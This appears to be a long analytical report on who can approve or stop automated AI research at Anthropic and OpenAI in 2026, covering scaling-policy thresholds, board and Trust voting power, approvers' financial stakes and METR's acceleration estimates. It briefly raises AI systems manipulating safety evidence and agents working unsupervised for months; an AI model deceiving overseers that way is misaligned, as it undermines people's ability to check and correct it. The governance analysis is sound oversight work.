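Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 found that employees using the company's best internal model put their productivity, in informal polls and interviews, at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. But METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to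 The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Anthropic's example, a rate of 1.9 would mean a gain of about 65-fold a year.

It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

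If human researchers ran short of easy ideas, progress without AI might fall to half its old rate. If agents made up the difference, the overall pace would stay the same and Anthropic would not meet the threshold, even though it would depend on agents for half its progress. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that it has been hard to put into practice. It is a poor test of whether people are still supervising the research, since agents could work unsupervised for months without doubling the pace of progress.

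### How Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends a lot on judgment. In February 2026, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

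By the summer, the estimated acceleration was close to the threshold. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later interpreted METR's broader investigation as showing that Anthropic had crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

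On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing that model's tests) that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on forecasts for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

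Counting forecasts is sensible, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. In early November Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic had METR withhold its forecasts for future models.

The company's conclusion on whether it has met the threshold belongs in a Risk Report, which the chief executive and the RSO approve. The policy doesn't call for a separate vote on the question by the board or the Trust.

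### What follows from meeting it

Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop any research. It brings in a plan of work that Anthropic intends to carry out whatever its competitors do, including:

- keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or models;
- completing ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
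- examining its models systematically for signs of misalignment, including by studying their internal workings;
- getting better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so.

The records would help an approver find out afterwards what agents had done, but research can continue while staff are still building the system. By April Anthropic had launched its planned security projects, though the policy calls for completing them.

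Shortly before its share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic was probably referring to this plan.

Anthropic recommends a much tougher standard for the whole industry. Developers at the threshold should make a strong argument that neither outsiders nor malicious insiders can use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. The controls on insiders should apply even to the chief executive. Since AI systems may have done much of the safety analysis by then, the developer should also consider whether those systems manipulated the evidence. An approver could refuse a project that failed this standard, but Anthropic has said that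 it "cannot commit" to following the standard unilaterally.

Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment in two situations, a narrower promise than the one it dropped in February. One is when it has a model that crosses the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then produce a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The November announcement seems to satisfy the condition about Anthropic's own model. But OpenAI announced its own "automated research intern" in September, so Anthropic could easily conclude that it lacks clear evidence that no competitor will have such a model soon.

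In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic would then have to match those competitors' overall safety before continuing. This promise would not apply if even one of them could not make that argument.

Anthropic can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Such a pause does not by itself stop agents from doing research inside the company.

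### External review

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if it has concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. In February none of the company's models required such a review, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

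The November announcement makes the first condition hard to apply. Read literally, the rule concerns individual models, but Anthropic based its determination on models it doesn't have yet. The company could argue that no existing model crosses the threshold, so it doesn't have to get a review yet. A critic could answer that Anthropic has met the threshold by its own account. The RSO would normally settle such a question, but the Trust can bypass it by requesting a review itself, in public or in private. Anthropic also needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

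Reviewers can publish their disagreements, subject to limits on confidential information, but they can't stop the research. Their comments may also come late, since Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to have the review come first in the future.

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models, which METR called Model 3 and Model 4. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, promised that day to publish within weeks the company's own analysis of its position under the policy.

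### Internal use and release

The policy covers internal deployment as well as release. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analyzed, it must publish a risk analysis of the new model. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Employees can use the model in the meantime.

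Risk Reports also have to cover internal models of this kind, including any that Anthropic is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the unreleased Model 2 alongside Mythos 5. It has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment, but the scaling policy doesn't give the board or the Trust a vote in that review. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, it has to explain in the next one how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

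Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary. The company deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so violating the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law.

### The Trust's power over directors

The trustees have several ways to learn about research. Anthropic has to brief them regularly on model training, test results and safeguards. An unnamed person told the reporter Cory Weinberg that they often attend board meetings. Morley and colleagues explained that the 2023 charter also entitled the trustees to advance notice of certain key actions. With enough notice they could object before an action goes ahead, but the right to notice doesn't itself let them block it.

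None of this lets the Trust order employees to stop a training run, so it has to work through the directors. It can't remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson explained in TheWrap's December 2023 article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

The board has seven directors, so four votes make a majority if everyone votes. The Trust elects three directors on its own, and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders influence, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

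Suppose all seven directors support a research program and the trustees want it stopped. The trustees can replace three directors with people who agree with them, but the board would still vote four to three to continue. To stop the program, they must also persuade one of the other four directors or get the nominating committee to accept a new seventh director. If the seventh director agreed with the trustees from the start, three replacements would be enough. The new majority could then order the chief executive to end the program and dismiss him if he refused.

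Shareholders could also challenge the Trust. The forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which analyzed an earlier charter, expected most of their power over the Trust to come from their ability to enforce a separate trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A lawsuit could easily take longer than a month of experiments, but the threat of one might make trustees hesitate to replace anyone.

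### The same month at Anthropic

Suppose the research team from the OpenAI example works at Anthropic instead and asks to run its 100 agents for 30 days without human review. Anthropic already uses the model internally.

| Body | When it would learn of the request | Must it consent? | What the policy leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research managers | At the start | Presumably, since they control staff and computing | Who can allow a month of unattended work |
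| RSO | If someone refers the request | Yes, if the request is a "relevant" decision | What makes a decision relevant |
| Chief executive | If managers or the RSO raise it, or with a Risk Report | Yes, if the plan depends on a Risk Report | Who prevails if he and the RSO disagree |
| Safety and risk committee | If management or the board tells it | No | What part it plays, since the policy doesn't mention it |
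| Board | With a Risk Report, or earlier if someone tells it | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | What counts as "a major role" for marginal risk |
| Trust | At a regular briefing or with a Risk Report | Only if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | How often the briefings take place |
| External reviewers | Within a week of the board and Trust receiving a report | No | Whether a threshold met by forecast makes review mandatory |

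Of the three, the RSO is the most likely to stop this project before it starts. If the RSO decides that running the agents for a month without human review is a relevant decision, the team needs approval, and the RSO can insist on weekly checks. If the RSO sees it as ordinary use of a model already in service, the agents can start at once.

The experiments look like fully autonomous research, since nobody will direct or check the agents for a month. It is less clear whether 100 agents make it "large-scale", because Anthropic doesn't define the term. If the research does count as large-scale, the company has to treat the model as posing significantly greater risks and publish an analysis, unless it has already published one that covers them. If it made that determination on day 1, it could publish on day 31, the day after the agents finished, and still meet the deadline.

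An employee could report a breach of the policy, anonymously or not, to the RSO or to an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. Anthropic would have to investigate promptly and, if it confirmed a breach that posed a material safety risk, promptly tell the board. Otherwise the board would hear about the report in a quarterly update, quite possibly after the project had ended. If the RSO had already interpreted the policy as allowing the project, the investigation might find no breach.

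Suppose the trustees hear about the project at a briefing on day 10 and want people to review the agents' work. They spend five days getting documents from management and two weeks finding three new directors. They replace the old ones on day 29, and the new board meets on day 32. By then the experiments are over, and the new directors would have needed a fourth vote in any case.

The trustees could act much faster if they heard on day 1 and had candidates ready. Delaware law allows shareholders to act in writing without a meeting, unless the company's charter forbids it. The trustees might then replace the directors on day 4, and the board could meet on day 5. If a fourth director agreed, the order to stop would prevent 25 of the 30 days of unreviewed work.

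Phoning the directors might be even quicker for the trustees. Three directors know that the Trust can remove them, so they have a reason to ask the chief executive for weekly reviews as soon as the trustees object. But they may doubt that the trustees would replace half the board over one month of small experiments. The threat is more believable when management has ignored the trustees' objections several times.

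The trustees would therefore do better to raise the question before any project comes up. When they choose a director, they could ask whether she would support requiring the board's approval for agents to work more than a week without human review. If four directors supported this rule, the research team would need the board's consent before day 1, and the trustees wouldn't have to remove anyone.

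## Who appoints, pays and can remove the approvers

At both companies, others can remove the people who could refuse a research project. Several of those people at Anthropic also own shares in the company, which listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share on 19 November 2026. By 3 December the price had reached $121.04, according to MarketBeat's automated stock report *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, and the table uses that price.

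| Approver | Who appoints them | Who can remove them | Money at stake | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC: Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano and others | The nonprofit's board, from among its own members | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit held 26 percent of the business in October 2025 | Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon |
| OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | The for-profit's board | The for-profit's board | He took no shares in the October 2025 restructuring | Director of OpenAI |
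| Anthropic's trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair), Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs | The trustees, for one year at a time | The other trustees, by not re-electing them | No financial stake in Anthropic | Shah and Fontaine run nonprofits; Stubbs is a Harvard physicist |
| Anthropic's safety and risk committee: Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | The Trust apparently elected both as directors | The Trust can remove the directors it elects | Liddell bought shares in November 2026 | Narasimhan runs Novartis; Liddell is a director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
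| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | The board | The board | Shares worth about $29.7 billion | Director and member of the Founder LLC |
| Anthropic's RSO: Jared Kaplan, named in 2024 | Anthropic's leadership | Presumably the chief executive or the board | Shares worth about $29.3 billion | Co-founder and member of the Founder LLC |

For Anthropic's founders, pay matters much less than shares, because any normal salary would be tiny next to shares worth $29.7 billion. Only independent directors sit on the board's compensation committee, according to Financial Express, so Amodei shouldn't be able to set his own salary.

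### The Responsible Scaling Officer's stake

Anthropic named Kaplan as RSO in October 2024 to succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. The prospectus lists 242,351,170 Class A shares for Kaplan as of 30 September 2026, including certain stock options and similar awards. McCandlish has slightly more. Any of the seven founders would have nearly the same conflict of interest in the post.

If the RSO refused to let research agents run for a month without human review, and the delay lowered the share price by 3 percent, Kaplan's shares would lose about $880 million. He and the other founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so his personal loss would be about $176 million. He would still have $5.7 billion for himself, and the loss could hardly change how he lives. But if he cares about the causes he plans to fund, he may also regret the $704 million they would lose.

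Anthropic's founders can't sell their shares freely for up to 365 days, and most other holders for up to 180 days, though employees who aren't founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Founders who approve something reckless might therefore still own all their shares when the damage becomes public, which gives them a reason to be cautious about harms that would appear within a year. The restrictions do little to discourage slower harms, and they also give founders a reason to keep revenue growing until they can sell.

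An RSO with no shares would be free of this conflict but might find it harder to refuse the chief executive. Kaplan has as many votes in the founders' company as Amodei and doesn't need the job, whereas an ordinary manager who depended on the salary would have more to lose from a quarrel with his boss. The best arrangement would probably be an officer with no shares whom only the board could dismiss.

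### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors choose new directors and decide who sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Altman was one of those directors when the company restructured in October 2025, so he had one vote on who would oversee him.

After OpenAI removed Altman from the committee in September 2024, its members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The last three have careers outside OpenAI, so they can more easily risk losing their seats. But OpenAI's two boards share nearly all their members. Committee members other than Kolter will probably also be directors of the for-profit company, and may have to review plans they have already approved as directors.

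The nonprofit board's choice of Christiano in September 2026 counts in its favor, because a board that wanted only agreement would have been unlikely to pick him. On the day he announced his appointment, he called rapid acceleration of AI an acute danger and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He had also worked at OpenAI before his time at Anthropic's Trust and in government, so he has seen the problem from several sides. However, the other committee members can outvote him, and the board can remove him from the committee.

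OpenAI's lower-level reviewers, the members of its Safety Advisory Group, have less protection because they are employees whom management can dismiss. Many OpenAI employees also own valuable equity. Altman, who makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, owned no shares after the restructuring, so a delay wouldn't cost him hundreds of millions of dollars in stock, whereas a delay at Anthropic could cost Amodei that much. Altman's power and reputation still depend on OpenAI's success.

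### The trustees and the directors they choose

Anthropic's Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Of the trustees, Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Stubbs joined in October.

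Trustees elect their successors, so the company's management doesn't decide who stays, at least under the published rules. But the short term makes each trustee dependent on the others, because one who keeps pressing for a confrontation with management needs her colleagues' votes to stay another year.

Turnover among the trustees has been high. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined the Trust. Later that year Kingston, a professor of business ethics, listed only Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke as trustees. Two of the four trustees in office in late October had joined since June. New trustees may be more independent, but they have had little time to learn which directors would stand up to the chief executive.

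Unpublished agreements might also limit the Trust's choices. The pseudonymous forum author loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted that the charter in force in early October referred to a "Voting Agreement" that apparently bound the Trust. Neither it nor the trust agreement was public, and loops thought it possible that the voting agreement required the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which would have left the trustees less free than the charter suggested.

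The trustees own no shares, but the founders' donations could still give some of them an indirect interest. The founders' pledges cover shares worth about $165 billion at the December price, and both Shah and Fontaine run organizations that rely on donors. A founder's gift to either organization could make it awkward for its head to oppose the founders. The Trust could prevent this by barring such gifts during a trustee's term and for some years afterwards.

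Trustees hold no shares, but the directors they elect can. MarketBeat reported that Liddell, one of the two members of the safety and risk committee, bought 42,168 shares at $83 the day after the listing, for about $3.5 million. The same report put his holding after the purchase at 24,096 shares, so at least one of the figures is wrong. Even the smaller holding would be worth about $2.9 million at the December price. Directors of ordinary companies often own shares, and investors like this because it gives them a common interest. That interest is a drawback on a committee that may have to recommend an expensive delay.

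His colleague Narasimhan has a different kind of interest. As the head of a drug company, he stands to gain from faster progress in AI. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust had appointed him, it said he shared its view that healthcare is one of the fields where AI could do the most good. He also has long experience of outside approval, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. These interests don't prove that either director would vote for a dangerous project, but they do mean that the committee can be less independent than the trustees.

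### Five classes of shares

Public investors buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold most of the Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote. The other three classes carry votes but no right to profits. The Trust's single Class T share elects its directors. The Founder LLC's single Class F share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees other than the founders are to receive Class E shares, which vote "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic.

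All the Class A shares together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many a fund buys, so the founders elect every director who isn't a Class T director. Each founder who remains in the Founder LLC has one vote on how to use its share, and a majority decides, so four founders are enough when all seven are present.

The seven together own about 10 percent of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so those four own a little under 6 percent. After they give away 80 percent of that, they would own just over 1 percent and still control the general vote. This protects them from shareholders who want faster growth, and would protect them equally well from shareholders who wanted more caution.

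If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes follow those of the public shareholders. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a candidate for the board. If 60 percent of the Class A votes support the candidate, Lichtenberg's account implies that the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40, and she wins. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

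The listing changed who elects the board. In early October, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, a class for investors, separately elected Yasmin Razavi. Now the founders' majority decides all three seats. Investors can no longer choose a director of their own, whether they think management is moving too slowly or too fast.

### Four votes out of seven

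The Tech Portal and other outlets count four of the seven board seats as the Trust's. The prospectus qualifies this slightly, giving the Trust the power to elect and remove those directors "generally". The qualifier fits the fourth seat, which the Trust can fill or empty only with the nominating committee's consent.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over board seats. That power is meant to make the board independent, but it also allows an executive to help choose the board's members.

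The table covers a hypothetical case in which Dario Amodei wants to continue a research program and some directors move to stop it. It is based on the assumptions that a majority of those voting decides and that the tie-breaking rule in the October charter remained in force after the listing.

| Directors voting to stop | Votes to stop and continue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust's own three | 3 to 4 | The program continues |
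| The Trust's three and the director the committee accepted | 4 to 3 | The program stops |
| The Trust's three and one founder-elected director | 4 to 3 | The program stops |
| Two of the Trust's three, the committee-accepted director and one founder-elected director | 4 to 3 | The program stops |
| The Trust's three, with the committee-accepted seat empty | 3 to 3 | Amodei breaks the tie, so the program continues |
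| The Trust's three, with that seat empty and Amodei unable to vote because of a conflict of interest | 3 to 2 | The program stops |

loops found the tie-breaking rule in Anthropic's charter. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the rule may have changed. It mattered in October because one of the Trust's four seats was empty, which left three directors from each side.

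If the rule still applies and the empty seat is the one that requires the nominating committee's acceptance, the committee can help Amodei by rejecting candidates, because every tie would go to him while the seat stayed empty. The Trust could avoid this by proposing someone the committee would be embarrassed to reject, such as a respected scientist with business experience. But a candidate chosen to please the committee may be less likely to vote against a founder.

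Once appointed, though, this director may be the most independent person on the board, because the Trust and the committee can remove her only if they both agree. Each of her six colleagues can be removed by a single group of voters.

It is somewhat uncertain which directors the Trust has chosen. When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority, but it didn't list them. loops inferred by elimination that Liddell was one. Kingston thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. If Kingston was right, the majority included a founder and the Trust had chosen only three outsiders. The table assumes that loops was right.

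Without a tie-breaking vote, a tied motion normally fails, so a tie would leave the agents running if the motion was to stop them and switched off if it was to approve them. A standing rule that long unsupervised research needs the board's approval would give the Trust's three directors a veto whenever only six directors voted. If Amodei can break ties, he would decide the outcome of either motion.

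### How founders and employees can override the Trust

The forum essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on unclear terms. Later disclosures clarified the terms, and the listing changed them.

Press accounts often mention a vote of 85 percent of shareholders, a figure from Anthropic's years as a private company. According to a source check by the reference site Longterm Wiki (2026), the thresholds depended on the date. From November 2024, one route required 85 percent of the general stockholder vote, and another included the consent of 75 percent of the founders' voting stock. Under the first route, nearly all the outside investors together could in principle have ended the Trust without the founders.

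NPR reported that the current rule requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. These accounts are consistent if the employees' Class E shares count in the shareholder vote, which would also explain why Anthropic created shares that vote only on a few subjects.

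It matters whose votes count towards the second majority. If the 50.1 percent attached to the Class F share counted, the founders could meet both conditions alone. If employees have a separate vote, the founders have to persuade people whose wealth also depends on the share price. Employees might resist because many joined Anthropic for its mission, but they might side with the founders if the trustees' demands threatened the value of everyone's shares.

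The requirement of seven signatures protects the Trust better than a high percentage would, because a single founder can save it even if investors and the other six want to end it. A trustee planning to replace directors over a research program therefore needs to know that at least one founder would defend her right to do so. But the founders have worked together for years, and the other six would put heavy pressure on a single holdout.

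It would be harder to leave the Trust in place and strip its stock of power. Under the October charter, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T stock. Those provisions would then be the only legal protection left, so it matters who can enforce them.

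### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against these other interests. Someone harmed by a research agent might sue for the injury itself, but can't ask a court to rule that the directors gave the public too little weight.

The plaintiffs in an unlisted company must together own at least 2 percent of its shares. In a listed company, they need 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic's outstanding shares would have cost about $22 billion. At the December price, $2 million buys about 16,500 shares, and a thousand people with $2,000 worth each could meet the threshold together. The listing has made these lawsuits much easier to bring, even for members of the public who couldn't have bought shares before it.

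A shareholder lawsuit on the company's behalf would still be difficult to win. The shareholders usually must have owned shares when the directors made the decision, and must explain why the board couldn't be trusted to bring the case itself. The law treats the directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not so poor that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. For example, directors might let agents work unsupervised for a month after reading a memo that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 percent and described the medical benefits. The shareholders might lose even if they showed that 1 percent was a better estimate.

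They couldn't rely on Amodei's $29.7 billion in shares either, because under the same law, owning shares in the company doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest when he weighs profit against the public benefit. The legislature made that rule because otherwise almost every founder and many directors would be unable to vote. But a founder's shares are the most obvious reason to doubt his judgment about an expensive delay, and the law disregards them.

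Scholars interviewed by the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, also considered Anthropic's public benefit purpose flexible. They said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The purpose could be used to defend either a safety committee's decision to pause, as protecting humanity, or a chief executive's decision to continue, as bringing cures sooner.

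OpenAI's for-profit company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. While it is unlisted, the 2 percent rule applies. Its nonprofit easily meets that rule but has little need to sue, because it can replace the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court over OpenAI's charitable obligations without owning a share, which gives the public some protection that Anthropic's structure lacks. If OpenAI lists its shares, as investors expect, the $2 million threshold will apply to it as well.

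### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers leave approval mostly to executives. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, negotiated for years for more independence. Its founders wanted a separate legal structure, possibly like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that May. A company that can refuse its laboratory independence can also decide how much authority the laboratory's internal councils have.

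Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 had corporate bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, approve the response when a model came near a dangerous level of capability. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. They knew the research well, but Google employed them and could replace them. The framework's September 2025 revision extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. On paper, this covers more of the research process than OpenAI's clear power over releases.

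Meta's framework of February 2025 left the decision to release a model to a leadership team, which could also demand more tests or safeguards. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders can't replace the directors who supervise him. A company with such control can resist pressure for years. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue at annual meetings, The Straits Times reported. The activists couldn't force a change through a vote.

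Elon Musk's xAI also relied on its own staff. Its risk management framework of August 2025 assigned internal "risk owners" to particular dangers. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose share offering in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk's hands. A risk owner who refused a project that Musk wanted would need Musk to change his mind. At Anthropic, which spread the founders' votes among seven people, an RSO in the same position could appeal to six other founders and to directors whom the chief executive didn't choose.

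## Whether the approvers know enough to judge

Even an approver who can refuse without fear needs to know enough to decide when she should. Suppose she is considering the request to run 100 agents for a month without human review. She would want to know how much of the company's research AI already does, which would help her tell whether the request is routine or a big step. She would also want to know whether AI is speeding up progress, because if it is, the models could change a lot before anyone looks at the results. And she would need evidence that the agents follow instructions and that people will be able to check the work at the end of the month.

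Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic conceded in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that finding out takes direct evidence from inside the companies.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's main measure is its R&D Automation Index, which it introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

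Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its AI research and development. It put 26 percent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and fairly small errors would matter. If 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and Claude wrongly rated one in ten collaborative tasks as led by AI, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 percent. Rating errors are less likely to explain the rise since February, because a rater with a steady bias should have inflated the earlier figure too, at least if Claude was already collaborating on much of the work.

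An approver would also want to know which work the agents lead. A 26 percent share is less worrying if the work is mostly debugging than if it includes designing training runs. The evaluator METR understood from Anthropic's staff that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though the staff saw "signs of life".

Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor measures like the index. No outsider appears to have repeated the ratings yet.

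OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced its "automated research intern". Before letting such a system run unsupervised for a month, an approver should ask how often it failed at its tasks and how often someone had to step in.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Agents can do much more of the work without producing better models any sooner, for example if their experiments have to wait for chips. The approver therefore needs to measure progress separately. The most thorough outside attempt to do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 key staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models.

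METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration but called this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

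METR estimated that Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace, as measured by Anthropic's own benchmark index. With 80 percent of that 0.9 increase attributed to AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI's contribution is large on these figures, but Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling, and an approver could reasonably decide either way on whether it has been met. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow.

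Estimates of the speedup from AI rose quickly that autumn. As Mowshowitz noted, Anthropic put it at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which also reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. METR got a higher figure because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Even a specialist like Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

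Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees can in principle see data on unreleased models, which gives them an advantage over the public. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, looked at other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A trustee who read only the public version would have underestimated the acceleration.

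Staff surveys are a poor substitute for this data. Employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Its objections to the report's staff survey included the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve these reports, so their access to the evidence apparently didn't prevent a weak argument.

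Outsiders can't properly check METR's November estimate either. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, ETV Bharat reported. He argued that revealing exactly what drove the speedup would help other developers go faster. That argument doesn't justify withholding the full version from Anthropic's own directors and trustees. But they might not find it conclusive, since METR and Anthropic researchers were both very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

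### OpenAI's perplexity scores

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, reports scores for OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on internal code that the company had kept out of their training. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8.

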